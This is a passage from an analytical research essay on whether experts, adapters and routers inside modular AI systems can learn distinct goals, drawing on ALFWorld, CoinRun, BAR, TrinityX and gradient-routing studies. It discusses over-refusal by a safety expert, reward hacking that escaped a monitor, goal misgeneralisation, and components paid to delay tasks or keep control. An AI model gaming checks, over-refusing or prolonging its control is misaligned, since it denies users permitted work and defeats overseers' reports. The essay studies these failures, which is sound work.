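Each adapter in the phase-level system specialised in one kind of action. Across 500 episodes, one adapter handled 73% of the actions that explored the house, another 82% of those that manipulated objects, a third 64% of the navigation moves, and the last 71% of the recoveries from mistakes. Random assignment would have given each 25%. The exploring adapter was less predictable than the manipulating one. Its choices had an entropy of 3.5 bits, equivalent to choosing among about 11 equally likely actions, while the manipulating adapter's had 0.5 bits, equivalent to fewer than two. Three people labelled the phases in 50 episodes by hand, and the router's choices matched their labels at 87% of steps.

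No one assigned these roles, but the team did force the adapters to differ. The training objective includes a diversity loss:

L_div = Σ_{i≠j} max(0, 0.1 − KL(π_i ‖ π_j))

KL measures how far apart two adapters' action probabilities are, and it is zero when they are identical. The diversity loss falls to zero once every pair of adapters has a KL of at least 0.1. Without this loss, all four adapters converged on the same policy and success fell to 88.3%, the same as the single small adapter. So persistence and a shared reward were not enough to make these components behave differently, let alone promote different outcomes. The diversity loss doesn't require different outcomes either, since two adapters can satisfy it by reaching the same outcome through different actions.

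### From long control to a complete policy

The argument that persistence leads to goals is most persuasive when a component runs from the first step of an episode to the last. Every action then comes from that component, so its weights define a complete policy, as an ordinary agent's weights do. Write z(e) for the component in charge of episode e and R(e) for the reward. Reinforcement learning adjusts the weights of component k to increase

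J_k = E[ R(e) | z(e) = k ]

This is exactly what training would increase if k were a separate agent that encountered only those episodes. Reinforcement learning sometimes produces agents that keep pursuing an outcome in unfamiliar environments, and there is no reason to expect a router to change that.

Even if the argument works, the component's goal may not be distinct, because all the components may have learned to promote the same thing.

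The argument also weakens as components keep control for less time. In the phase-level ALFWorld system, an adapter keeps control for 4.8 steps on average. In 85.4% of episodes, an adapter regains control after another has acted. It can then resume an interrupted course of action, but the state it inherits and the final reward depend on what the other adapters did in the meantime.

### Roles within one plan

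Exploring, manipulating, navigating and recovering could all be stages of a single plan, and the shared reward gives us good reason to think so. The option-critic method makes this explicit. When option ω is running and the system arrives in state s′, the value of being there is

U(ω, s′) = (1 − β(s′)) Q(s′, ω) + β(s′) V(s′)

If the option is certain to stop, β is 1 and the value is V(s′), the reward expected from then on. Suppose an exploring option can either find the mug and hand over control, which leads to success 90% of the time, or enter another unseen room, which does so 40% of the time. Training favours finding the mug, even though a different option will wash it, and an option that explored for exploration's sake would earn less.

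The phase-level system assigns credit more coarsely. It makes eight attempts, ranks them by their results and updates the selected adapters according to how well each attempt went as a whole. An adapter can thus be reinforced for a success that another adapter completed.

One of the team's failed episodes shows how a single plan can look like a conflict. The task was to put a clean mug in the coffee machine. The exploring adapter found the mug in the first eight steps, and the manipulating adapter began to clean it. At step 16, the router passed control to the navigating adapter, which left the sink before the cleaning was finished. The exploring and navigating adapters then alternated until the attempt failed at step 31. The team attributes this to the router reacting to a small change in the observation and switching too early, though an onlooker might conclude that one component was trying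 to clean the mug while another was trying to get away from the sink. Rapid switching like this accounted for 23% of the failures in a sample of 100.

However, the shared reward can correct an adapter only in situations where that adapter acts. If the router hands over control as soon as the mug comes into view, the exploring adapter rarely has to act with the mug in view. An adapter that searches for the mug and one that searches for new rooms could then earn the same reward, because the router always switches before their behaviour would diverge. As the router gets better at switching on time, training provides less evidence about which of the two adapters has been learned.

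### Two experts and two kinds of maze

The gap is wider when the router assigns whole episodes. Experts trained on different episodes can learn different proxies for the same reward, and each proxy may work perfectly on its expert's episodes. This would be goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them to pursue something other than what its training was supposed to reward.

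The best-known example comes from CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When they moved the coin, the agents often ignored it and ran to the end of the level, still avoiding the obstacles. The agents missed the coin much less often when the team put it in random places in a small share of the training levels.

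Running right in CoinRun might be little more than a habit. The same researchers trained agents in mazes where the cheese was always in the top right corner. After they moved the cheese, the agents still found their way to the corner. Since each maze needs a different route, reaching the corner is better evidence than running right that the agents were promoting an outcome.

An invented example shows how a router could cause two such errors at once. Every maze has four rooms, one of which contains a gem. Reaching the gem earns a reward of 1, while entering any other room ends the episode with no reward. In hedge mazes, the gem is always in the north-east room and a lamp is in a room chosen at random. In stone mazes, the gem and the lamp are always in the same room, which may be any of the four. The router uses the walls to tell the mazes apart, gives hedge mazes to expert A and stone mazes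 to expert B, and leaves the chosen expert in charge until the episode ends.

Each rule for choosing a room earns the following average reward:

| Rule | Hedge mazes (expert A) | Stone mazes (expert B) | An equal mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the gem | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Go to the north-east room | 1 | 0.25 | 0.625 |
| Go to the lamp | 0.25 | 1 | 0.625 |

Expert A gets the full reward whether it heads for the gem or the north-east room, and expert B gets it whether it heads for the gem or the lamp, so the reward doesn't favor either rule for either expert. If the room's position and the lamp's light are easier to learn than the gem's appearance, A may learn to reach the north-east room and B to reach the lamp.

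We could then put both experts in new mazes where the gem, the lamp and the north-east corner are in three different rooms. A would go north-east, B would go to the lamp, and neither would go to the gem. Both would have the same view of the maze and navigate it equally well, and each would reach its own room far more often than the one time in four expected by chance. The experts would have distinct goals, even though a single reward trained them both.

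Each expert becomes a complete policy because it stays in charge for a whole episode, and the two policies differ because each expert sees only one kind of maze. If the router picked an expert at random for each episode and kept it in charge throughout, both experts would see the equal mix of mazes, where heading for the gem earns 0.375 more than either proxy.

A single network trained on all the mazes could still go wrong by learning to go north-east in hedge mazes and to the lamp in stone-walled mazes. But it would have to learn both rules and when to apply each, which makes going to the gem relatively easier to learn. A router selects the expert before either one acts, so each expert needs only one rule.

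The router also has to be fairly accurate. If a share x of expert A's mazes are stone ones, going to the north-east room earns 1 − 0.75x on average. At 10%, that is 0.925, and going to the gem earns 0.075 more. The CoinRun result suggests that even a few such counterexamples can make a large difference. Many routers would send an expert some of them, because their assignments vary before becoming stable. The phase-level router, for instance, begins training with a setting meant to encourage varied choices, and its choices become more consistent later.

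Langosco and colleagues showed that a complete policy can learn the wrong goal. This reply depends on the further inference that two experts sharing a reward would learn different wrong goals, which is its weak point. Their agents also had to work out the task from images and rewards, whereas adapters on a language model start from the same pretrained network and can read the task in words. In ALFWorld, for example, the instruction names the mug and the coffee machine. Sharing this description of the intended outcome may make the adapters less likely to learn proxies, but it wouldn't remove the ambiguity if the instruction and the proxy always agreed in training.

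EMO supports one premise of the reply, that a router can give groups of experts very different material to learn from. Wang and colleagues compared how the model used its experts on 24 subjects. In the later layers, the similarity in expert use between most pairs of subjects was below 0.4 for EMO and above 0.6 for the ordinary model, where 1 means identical use. These measurements don't show whether different material leads to different goals. Comparing learned with random assignment, as suggested earlier for adapters, could test that here, using mazes where the gem and the proxies are in different rooms.

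## Experts trained on separate objectives

In the maze example, a single reward produced two goals by accident, because the router gave each expert only part of the evidence. Engineers can also give components different objectives on purpose, and several teams have done so to add skills to a model or to contain unwanted behaviour. This looks like the most direct way to give components distinct goals.

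Training experts on separate objectives gives the parts of a system distinct goals only if three conditions hold. The objectives must favour different actions in at least some situations. Training must turn that difference into different goals. Each expert must also keep its goal, and some control over the system's actions, after a router combines them.

### Four ways to separate objectives

The simplest way to give experts separate objectives is to train them on separate data. In *FlexOlmo*, Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) trained language-model experts independently on collections such as news, academic papers, computer code and Reddit posts, so that owners of private text could contribute to a model without sharing the text. Every expert learned to predict the next token, so their objectives differed only in which text they had to predict, and none rewarded an outcome in the world.

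Separate rewards go further. One expert might earn a reward for a correct answer to a mathematics problem, and another for a program that passes its tests. But if no task is of both kinds, we can combine the two rewards into one:

R(e) = R_maths(e) if e is a mathematics task, and R_code(e) if e is a coding task

Training the experts on separate rewards is then the same as training both on R and sending each expert one kind of task. The single goal of solving the task correctly would satisfy both rewards. The objectives conflict only if they score the same situation differently. For example, a reward for answering and a reward for refusing would conflict when someone asks a dangerous question.

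An engineer can also keep a single loss and control which component learns from it. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, do this with masks. For a training example e, the weights of component i change in proportion to

−m_i(e) · ∂L/∂θ_i

A component learns normally from an example when its mask m_i is 1. When the mask is 0, it learns nothing from that example but still helps produce the output. The masks direct learning updates rather than inputs, despite the method's name, and the engineer sets them using labels on the data.

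The fourth way is to have a manager set a worker's objective while the system runs. Peter Dayan and Geoffrey Hinton proposed this in 1993 as feudal reinforcement learning. The manager assigns a subgoal, such as reaching a particular room, and the worker receives a reward for achieving it even if the whole task fails. The worker receives nothing for advancing the task in some other way, a rule that Dayan and Hinton called reward hiding.

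Suppose a manager sends a robot's worker to the kitchen to get a cup, and there is also a cup in the hall. A worker trained only on the manager's reward should walk past the cup in the hall, while a component trained on the reward for the whole task should pick it up. The two then have different goals, but the worker's is an assigned subgoal that should change when the manager names another room. Going to the kitchen could become the worker's own goal if the manager nearly always named the kitchen during training, because a worker that ignored the command and went there would get almost the full reward. FeUdal Networks, a system that Alexander Vezhnevets and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2017, makes the two components' goals more alike by giving the worker the task reward as well as a reward for following the manager.

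### Training experts apart and merging them

Branch-Train-MiX, which Sainbayar Sukhbaatar and colleagues introduced in 2024, trains copies of a language model on different domains and turns their feed-forward networks into the experts of one model. It then trains the merged model further on all the domains. FlexOlmo, by Shi and colleagues, leaves out that last stage. It trains each expert alongside a frozen copy of a public model, with the attention layers frozen too. Each expert also gets its own router vector, which is trained to weigh that expert against the public one. To merge the experts, the engineers stack these vectors into one router. When Shi and colleagues trained experts without the shared public model, the experts diverged too much to merge well.

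Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues (2026), in *Train Separately, Merge Together*, extended this approach to the later stages of training, in which a model learns to follow instructions and earn rewards. They call their system BAR, for Branch-Adapt-Route. They started from a chat model with 7 billion parameters and built a pair of experts for each new domain. One of the pair, the anchor, was a frozen copy of the original model's feed-forward networks, and the other learned the domain in up to three stages:

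- Mid-training continued next-token prediction on a large body of text from the domain. The shared layers stayed frozen.
- Supervised finetuning taught the expert to imitate example answers. The layers that read tokens in and turn hidden states back into tokens could now change.
- Reinforcement learning rewarded answers that a program could check. All the shared layers, including attention, could change.

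The mathematics and code experts went through all three stages. The tool-use expert, which learned to call outside software, and the safety expert, which learned to refuse harmful requests, received only supervised finetuning.

To merge the experts, the team put all four beside the anchor and averaged any shared layers that had come to differ. They then trained the router alone, on 5% of the finetuning data. Each category's score is an average over its benchmarks, with 100 as the maximum:

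| Category | Original model | Matching expert with its anchor | Merged model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 23.6 | 55.8 | 56.2 |
| Code | 11.8 | 50.4 | 49.9 |
| Tool use | 25.3 | 46.4 | 45.6 |
| Safety | 51.3 | 94.6 | 94.0 |

The merged model kept nearly everything that the separate experts had learned. Its average over seven categories was 49.1, compared with 47.8 for a single model retrained on all four domains without mid-training and 50.5 for one retrained with it. The gains came with a drop in the conversation score, from 48.9 to 38.7. Replacing the mathematics expert with a better one raised the mathematics score by 13 points and moved no other category by much more than one point.

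### Preserved skills and preserved goals

The merged model clearly kept the experts' skills, but that isn't yet evidence that it kept any goals. A model that solves mathematics problems only when asked would get the same benchmark score as one that would also steer an unrelated conversation towards mathematics, and only the second would be promoting an outcome of its own. The team also didn't test whether the experts had goals before the merger, so there was no known goal to look for afterwards.

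The safety score is similarly ambiguous. It mostly measures whether the model refuses harmful requests, and an expert could score well by habitually refusing when it sees dangerous words. The score also measures the whole merged model, which already scored 74.9 before the team added the safety expert, so the other components account for a good part of the result.

One of the safety benchmarks measures something other than skill. It tests how often a model wrongly refuses harmless requests that resemble attempts to trick it, with higher scores meaning fewer wrong refusals. The original model scored 100, and the safety expert with its anchor scored 88.4. The merged model scored 88.0, although the other three experts had each scored at least 99 with their anchors. The safety expert's tendency to refuse too much, which its training was meant to avoid, seems to have carried over to the merged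 model. This is closer to what we would expect if a component's goal survived merging, but over-refusal could also be a habit rather than a goal.

A better test would put the safety expert and the code expert, each with its anchor, in the same simulated office. The task would be to free up disk space, and the quickest method would delete a colleague's only copy of a report. If the safety expert protected the report in several ways, including some that didn't involve refusing, it would plausibly have a goal. The team could then repeat the test in the merged model with the router fixed on the safety expert. If the same preference appeared, that would be evidence that the goal had survived the merge.

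### How much the experts share

One objection to treating such experts as separate agents is that they share most of what makes them act. A BAR expert is a set of feed-forward networks that relies on the shared attention layers to bring in information about the task, and it was never trained to work without its anchor.

The shared layers seem to matter a lot for reinforcement learning. When Morrison and colleagues kept them frozen, the reward in mathematics training stayed flat. It rose once the layers could change, so part of what the mathematics model learned lay outside its expert. The code expert changed the attention layers in a different way, while the tool-use and safety experts left them unchanged. Averaging these layers across the four models therefore keeps about a quarter of each change and applies it to every expert. If reinforcement learning had produced a goal in the mathematics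 model, part of that goal might now be in layers that all the experts use.

This objection weakens the case for distinct goals but does not defeat it. Adapters regularly redirect what a large shared network does by adding a small set of weights. The objection is right, however, that training an expert on its own reward does not by itself confine the result to that expert.

The experts' training data also overlapped. After supervised finetuning on mathematics examples alone, the mathematics expert scored 15.7 on conversation and 43.2 on safety. Mixing in the general data used to train the original model raised these scores to 40.9 and 72.7, and the mathematics score rose as well. The team mixed in general data for every expert, so each learned the same general conduct of a helpful assistant along with its speciality. We should therefore expect the experts to behave alike where their specialised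 data gives no guidance.

Engineers have a practical reason to keep experts similar. Morrison and colleagues also built a version of Branch-Train-MiX from five fully independent models and trained a router over them. It did better than BAR on mathematics, at 62.1, but much worse on code, at 32.1, and scored 46.7 overall. They attribute this to independent experts performing better individually but combining less well. When they averaged the weights of whole models that had been through mid-training, the result barely functioned, scoring 6.5 overall. A method that depends on experts staying close to a common anchor leaves less room for their goals to diverge, though similar weights don't guarantee similar goals.

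### Blending within each token

BAR runs all five experts on every token by default, so its switch rate is zero even though no single expert determines the output. When the team let only one expert run per token, the mathematics score dropped to 12.2, below that of the original model. The safety score held up much better, at 86.5. The merged model's success in mathematics therefore depends on combining experts. This doesn't prove that the mathematics expert can't do mathematics by itself, because the router may have picked the wrong expert for many of the mathematical tokens.

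Blending can also combine the objectives themselves, even if the experts have nothing else in common. A standard form of reinforcement learning for language models rewards good answers and penalises the model for moving away from its starting probabilities, p₀. For a single decision, the best policy for reward r_i is

p_i(a) ∝ p₀(a) exp(r_i(a) / β)

where a is an action and β sets the strength of the penalty. Now let a router average the experts' log-probabilities, using weights w_i that sum to one. The blended policy is

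p(a) ∝ p₀(a) exp(Σ_i w_i r_i(a) / β)

This is exactly the policy that a single model would learn from the weighted average of the rewards. Suppose one expert gives "approve" and "deny" scores of 2 and 0, so alone it would approve 88% of the time. Another gives them scores of 0 and 3, so alone it would deny 95% of the time. An equal blend has scores of 1 and 1.5 and denies 62% of the time, which would look to an observer like one hesitant decision-maker. The formula is only a rough guide to experts inside a network, because they blend hidden states that later layers transform. If the weights depend on the input, the compromise between the objectives will vary with it.

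TrinityX is a good place to look for such compromises because its experts have objectives that people often describe as values. *Too Helpful, Too Harmless, Too Honest or Just Right?* (Kashyap, Dras and Naseem, 2025) describes three adapters for Meta's language model LLaMA-2-7B. One was trained for helpfulness on 20,000 instructions with answers, one for harmlessness on about 27,000 safe question-and-answer pairs, and one for honesty on questions that invite common misconceptions. At each feed-forward layer, a router weights the outputs of all three adapters and adds them. Unlike mathematics and code, these objectives can favour different answers to the same question, but the router always combines all three adapters rather than giving one sole control.

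In the reported results, the full TrinityX system won 96.75% of comparisons on helpfulness and scored 98.66% on a measure of truthful and informative answers. An earlier system, H³Fusion, scored 80.00% and 41.73%. TrinityX gave slightly more unsafe answers, 30.03% compared with 28.80%.

There are reasons to give these numbers little weight. According to the paper, every expert takes in a 500-dimensional TF-IDF vector, a list of word frequencies weighted by how rare each word is, and outputs 64 numbers. An expert inside LLaMA-2-7B would have to read and write hidden states of 4,096 numbers, and the method section describes no step to connect the two. The text also attributes a rise in the honesty score from 78.44% to 93.91% to one of the design's main features, but the table lists the higher score for the version without that feature. Finally, the name of an objective may poorly describe what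 an adapter learned from it, since the version finetuned for harmlessness gave unsafe answers 23.10% of the time, compared with 2.13% for the version finetuned for honesty.

### Training the parts together again

Separate objectives may not last if the system later trains as a whole. In the original Branch-Train-MiX, every expert goes back to learning from one loss after merging. But as with the shared reward in ALFWorld, that loss would not remove a difference in goals if joint training never included situations where the goals called for different actions.

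*An Efficient and Modular Framework for Targeted Harm Mitigation in LLMs* (Campbell, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of combining separate and joint training. In the system it describes, a language model writes a response, and a router classifies it as harmless or as containing one of six kinds of harm, such as profanity, social bias or violence. If the router finds harm, it selects the matching aligner, an adapter that rewrites the response. The aligner writes the whole correction, so it has the lasting control that BAR's experts lack.

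All three versions learned by imitating safe responses. In the frozen version, each aligner first learned to correct its own kind of harm and then stayed fixed while the router trained. In the joint version, the aligners started the same way but kept training alongside the router. In the cold-start version, the router and the aligners trained together from the beginning. The table shows how often a judge model preferred the correction to the original response, as a share of comparisons averaged over the six kinds of harm. The columns cover two test sets and two sizes of IBM's Granite model.

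| Training | SafeRLHF, 2B | SafeRLHF, 8B | HarmfulQA, 2B | HarmfulQA, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen aligners | 91% | 88% | 97% | 97% |
| Joint training after separate training | 78% | 84% | 95% | 97% |
| Cold start | 85% | 82% | 99% | 99% |

On SafeRLHF, joint training after a separate start made the aligners worse, especially in the smaller model. On HarmfulQA, the differences were small and the cold start did best. The results don't consistently favor separate training. They also don't show whether joint training made the aligners more alike, because win rates don't measure similarity. The design may also limit convergence, because the router sends each response to one aligner, so even in joint training the aligners learn mostly from different responses.

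The aligners probably never had distinct goals. They all learned to replace harmful responses with harmless ones, and they differ in the kind of harm they were shown. A 2-billion-parameter Granite model with no adapter, following a written instruction to correct the response, won 99% of its comparisons on SafeRLHF, so the shared base model could already make these corrections. One could test whether the aligners' aims differ by giving the profanity aligner a violent response that contains no swearing. If it removed the violence, it would share a broader aim with the violence aligner; otherwise, it might have a narrower goal or just a narrower skill.

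### Diamonds and ghosts

The clearest case of separated goals comes from a much smaller system. Cloud and colleagues trained a policy in a grid of 25 squares, where a diamond and a ghost appeared in random places. An episode ended when the agent reached either one, or after 32 steps. The policy had two experts and a gating network that blended their outputs, and all three received the whole grid as input.

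The team wanted an agent that went to the diamond, but in only some episodes could the training process check which square the agent had reached. When a checked episode ended at the diamond, a mask allowed only the diamond expert to learn, and the gating network learned to favour that expert. Checked episodes that ended at the ghost trained the ghost expert in the same way. In unchecked episodes, both experts learned normally. After training, the team gave the diamond expert sole control.

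The masks in effect turn one reward into two. If the process checks every episode, the diamond expert learns only from those that end at the diamond, and training increases

E[ R(e) · D(e) ]

where D(e) is 1 if the episode ends at the diamond and 0 otherwise. If it checks a share p of episodes, the diamond expert also learns from unchecked visits to the ghost, which count for 1 − p as much. With p at 5%, a ghost would be worth 0.95 of a diamond, which hardly looks like a separate objective.

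Yet at 5%, the diamond expert did about as well as policies from other methods with six times as many checks, and it achieved a nontrivial score even at 1%. Cloud and colleagues attribute this to what they call absorption. Once a few masked updates have made one expert useful for reaching diamonds, that expert contributes to similar unchecked episodes and takes on most of the learning from them. The gating network probably helps, because an expert's gate weight scales its gradient.

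Ordinary training with a penalty for ghosts did worse. The agent could see which squares the process would check, so it learned to avoid ghosts on those squares and visit nearby ghosts on the others.

The diamond expert's behavior on these grids meets the definition of a goal. The squares move from one episode to the next, so reaching the diamond takes different moves each time, and the expert headed there even when no one was checking. The ghost expert had the same information and went somewhere else. The result has three limitations. The experts' goals led to distinct behavior only after the experimenters gave one expert control, since the full policy blends the two. Nobody tested whether the experts would adapt to a change such as swapping the left and right controls. And the separation came from the experimenters' labels, which were also used to train the gating network, rather than from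 anything the router discovered.

A system that sent each input to a single expert would need much more complete labels. Cloud and colleagues compared the two approaches in a small language model, with children's stories about trees as the material to isolate. A version that assigned each labelled story to one expert worked only when every story about trees had a label. Otherwise, the expert for ordinary stories learned about trees from the unlabelled ones. Stray examples can erase a difference between experts, much as the misrouted mazes could.

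*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) applies the method to reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. The technique, GRAFT, directs hacking into a removable adapter. In one experiment, the trained model used trivial tests to cheat in up to 38% of its attempts, and removing the adapter cut all types of hacking to nearly zero. The adapter also captured hacks that a monitor could not detect, whereas penalising or filtering out detected hacks left many of these in place.

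What the adapter learned sometimes carried over to other kinds of reward hacking in other environments, which a fixed habit would not explain well. But removing the adapter shows only that the cheating depended on it. Testing whether the adapter promotes high scores as an outcome would require leaving it in place, closing the loophole the model usually exploits, and seeing whether the model finds another.

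## Rewarding the router and paying components to be chosen

Training can also give the parts of a system different goals, depending on which parts receive the reward. In some systems the reward trains only the router, and the components never change. Other systems train the router and the components together on one reward. A few, mostly modelled on markets, charge a component for taking control and pay it for the results. Only the market systems let a component's own score rise while the whole system does worse.

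### Training the router alone

Zhang, Feng and You (2025), in *Router-R1*, built a router from a language model with 3 billion parameters. The router reasons in text about a question, can send a query to one of several other models, and reads the reply before continuing. It may do this up to four times before giving its answer. Training maximises

E[ r(x, y) − β ln( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) ]

where x is the question, y is the text the router produces, π is the router in training and π_ref is a reference model. The reward has three parts:

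r = R_format + (1 − α) R_outcome + α R_cost

- R_format is −1 if the text breaks the required layout and 0 otherwise. A broken layout also sets the other two parts to zero.
- R_outcome is 1 if the answer matches the correct one exactly and 0 otherwise.
- R_cost lies between 0 and 1, and it falls when the router calls larger models or receives longer replies.

With α = 0.2, a correct answer with a cost reward of 0.5 earns 0.9, and a wrong answer with the best possible cost reward earns 0.2. If α were above 0.5, the cheapest wrong answer would earn more than the most expensive right one. Zhang and colleagues set α to 0 in their main experiments, so they did not reward the router for saving money.

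The logarithm in the objective penalises the router for drifting from the reference model. Suppose the reference model calls an expensive model 90% of the time and a cheap one 10% of the time, and calling the cheap one earns 0.2 more reward. If routing is a single decision and β = 0.1, the best policy under the penalty still calls the cheap model only 45% of the time. A trained router's preference for one model may therefore be left over from before training rather than produced by the reward.

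Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *xRouter*, reward low cost only when the task succeeds:

R = R_binary × (K − λC)

R_binary is 1 for success and 0 for failure, C is the total cost of the calls, K is a fixed bonus and λ sets how much cost reduces the reward. The router gets no reward for a failure, however cheap, but it can still gain by accepting more errors. If K = 1 and λ = 0.5, an expensive model that succeeds 90% of the time at a cost of 0.8 gives the router an average reward of 0.54, while a cheap one that succeeds 60% of the time at a cost of 0.1 gives it 0.57. Training would favour the cheap model, even if the user would happily pay for the better one.

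Reinforcement learning can greatly improve this kind of system. In *MAESTRO*, Wu, Zhai and colleagues (2026) trained a router with 4 billion parameters to answer questions about images such as charts, geometry problems and medical scans. At each step the router can call one of five frozen models and choose which of several packaged procedures that model should use. The reward is 1 for a correct final answer, with a penalty of 1 for a badly formed attempt. Training raised average accuracy over ten benchmarks from 52.7% to 70.1%. Answering directly gave 54.7%, so access to the other models didn't help on average until the router had learned to use them. The training also improved the router's own reasoning and its handling of the format, so we can't credit the whole gain to better selection.

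A router can be much smaller than the systems it selects. In *SLMs as Multi-Agent Routers*, Kondapalli, Ng and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model, the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3, to choose among specialised search agents, first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning. Before finetuning, it chose the right sources more often than the three larger models they compared it with, though only 44% of the time. The reward depended on how well the choice suited the query's topic and how good the retrieved results were. The trained router averaged 0.771 on NDCG@10, which scores the ranking of the top ten results up to a maximum of 1. Amazon's Nova Lite scored 0.594 and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.552, but both were prompted without finetuning. The gap was widest on queries that seemed to suit a specialised agent but fell outside its expertise, where the trained router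 scored 0.918 and the other two scored 0.539 and 0.490.

None of this training changes the selected models' weights, so they gain no new goals from it and keep whatever values they already have. Zhang and colleagues also exclude the selected models' replies from the loss, so the router isn't trained to imitate those replies. The router can affect what a model does by writing its instructions, but an aim that comes from those instructions is an assigned subgoal and should disappear when the instructions change.

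Any new goal would belong to the router, because it affects every later step, receives the history of the task and is rewarded for an outcome that it can reach in different ways. It might learn to promote correct answers, low spending or a proxy such as calling a model with a familiar name. Qian and colleagues make such a proxy less likely by periodically changing the list of models and their prices during training. Wu and colleagues added two new models and four new procedures to their system without retraining the router. The system averaged 59.5% on four difficult benchmarks, so the router had learned more than a fixed list of models and procedures to choose.

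One could test whether a router like the one in xRouter values low spending for its own sake by telling it that the user has already paid for unlimited use of every model. A router that wants correct answers at a reasonable price should then call the best model whenever that helps. If it still chose cheap models and gave worse answers, it would have either a goal of its own or a habit of choosing those models. Rearranging the prices would help to separate the two, since a router acting from habit might keep choosing the models that used to be cheap.

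### One reward for the router and its components

The phase-aware system in the simulated house trained its router and adapters on the same task reward. To see what this does, let ρ be the router's policy with weights φ, and π_k the policy of component k with weights θ_k. At step t the router reads the history h_t and selects component z_t, which takes action a_t. If J is the average reward R for an episode, then

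∂J/∂φ = E[ R Σ_t ∂ ln ρ(z_t | h_t) / ∂φ ]

∂J/∂θ_k = E[ R Σ_{t : z_t = k} ∂ ln π_k(a_t | h_t) / ∂θ_k ]

The router's sum covers every step, but a component's sum covers only the steps at which it acted. A component that acts twice in an episode therefore gets much less training from it than one that acts thirty times. Both expressions are still gradients of the same J. All components have the same score, so none can improve its own by lowering another's.

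This remains true under many methods that divide credit unevenly. Suppose a travel agent's flight and hotel components together earn a reward of 10 for a trip. The reward would have been 7 with a standard replacement for the flight component, and 4 with a standard replacement for the hotel component. If each component's credit is the reward it added, the flight component gets 3 and the hotel component gets 6. But the hotel component's choices can't affect the 4, because its replacement would have booked the hotel for that trip, so it can raise its credit by 1 only by raising the trip's reward by 1.

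Some methods of dividing credit do create separate objectives. Suppose the system divides a reward of 1 among its components in proportion to the number of steps each takes. The hotel component takes 5 of 10 steps and gets 0.5. If it stretched its work to 15 steps, the total would rise to 20 and its share to 0.75, while the flight component's share would fall from 0.5 to 0.25. The hotel component therefore has an incentive to stay in control even when this doesn't improve the trip.

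Chang, Kaushik and colleagues (2020) make a similar distinction between one agent and several in *Decentralized Reinforcement Learning*. They argue that the weights of a network trained by backpropagation all help solve one optimisation problem, whereas each agent in a multi-agent system has its own. In practice the distinction can be a little less clear, since a router may have an extra penalty for switching or for uneven use. As the maze example showed, components trained on a shared target may still learn different goals. But any difference would come from what each component encountered, since the reward doesn't set them against each other.

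### Does ordinary training reward being selected?

An ordinary expert's gradient has no term that rewards being selected, but the expert can still influence later routing, partly because it helps determine the text that follows. Suppose an expert that handles Python code makes the model slightly more likely to start writing a script. The routers would then select that expert for many of the script's tokens.

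Training wouldn't reward the expert for this extra work. It would strengthen the tendency to write a script if doing so led to a better answer, and weaken it if the answer was worse. More work gives the expert more gradient, but this only creates more opportunity for the expert to change. If the script made no difference to the reward, training wouldn't penalize the tendency, so an expert could keep a habit that happens to increase its own use.

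The feedback loop that sends more inputs to experts that are already busy looks more like competition. It resembles natural selection in that early success leads to more chances, but ordinary training doesn't copy busy experts, delete idle ones, or let an expert pass on a trait that gets it selected. Load balancing also counteracts the loop.

*Autonomy-of-Experts Models* (Lv, Xie and colleagues, 2025) removes the router and has experts select themselves. Each expert in a layer first multiplies the token's hidden state by its own small matrix. The model measures the norm (length) of each resulting vector, and only the experts with the largest norms finish the computation. A softmax over those norms sets their weights in the output.

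Lv and colleagues describe the experts as aware of their own capacity, but the evidence for this is mixed. They first removed the routers from two existing models and selected experts by norm, without further training. The best MMLU scores without routers were 66.7% for Mixtral, down from 70.4%, and 38.0% for Phi-3.5-MoE, down from 78.2%. They also compared models with 732 million parameters, where the best model trained to select experts by norm averaged 44.5% over eight tasks, compared with 43.7% for the best conventional model.

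In this design, an expert's weights affect whether it runs, but training still doesn't reward it for being selected. The norm replaces the router's score, and training adjusts it by the same rule, according to whether the expert's output improves on the current blend. If an expert produced large norms for every token, training would reduce them on the tokens it handled badly. Lv and colleagues found that these models generally spread work more evenly across experts than conventional ones do, although competition to be selected might have been expected to make the split less even.

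### Experts that compete for training data

Lovett, Lim and Vosoughi (2026), in *Game-Theoretic Data Allocation for Expert Specialization and Routing*, do treat experts as players with their own payoffs. Their system, INFLENS, places prompts in a space whose seven axes reflect properties such as harmfulness and privacy. Each player chooses a position x_i in that space. Its share of a prompt at point b, and its overall payoff, are

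G_i(b) = f(x_i, b) / Σ_j f(x_j, b)

u_i = E[ G_i(b) ]

where f is a positive function that measures the influence of a player at x_i on a prompt at b. If two players have influences of 3 and 1 on a prompt, they get 75% and 25% of its training signal. If the weaker player moves and raises its influence to 3, each gets half. The shares always sum to one, so whatever one player gains the others lose.

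This is a payoff for being selected, but it trains only the positions. A position is the part of an expert that competes, and it is a point in a seven-dimensional space that can't choose words or actions. The adapter attached to each position chooses the words, and it is trained to predict text, with the shares as weights on its loss, not to be selected. Lovett and colleagues also compared the positions with those from soft k-means, a standard method for grouping data that involves no players, and found that the two performed about equally well.

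The competition produces useful specialists. On about 90% of held-out prompts, the adapter with the largest share also predicted the text best, compared with about 15% when the team shuffled the shares among prompts. In another test, 94% of a set of harmful requests went to one position. Retraining only the adapter there on safe responses cut the success rate of these requests from 51% to 2%, while retraining a different adapter on the same data had no effect. The original training data had included unsafe responses, so the adapter had probably learned to comply by imitation, which doesn't require a goal of causing harm or winning prompts.

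### Paying for control

A flat fee for each selection would give a component that chooses actions a reason to interfere with the task. Suppose it receives the task's reward of 1 for success, plus a fee c for each step it is in charge. It can finish now, with a 90% chance of success, or delay for five steps, which lowers the chance to 80%. Delaying gives a higher expected reward if 5c is more than 0.1, so a fee of just over 0.02 per step is enough to favor delay.

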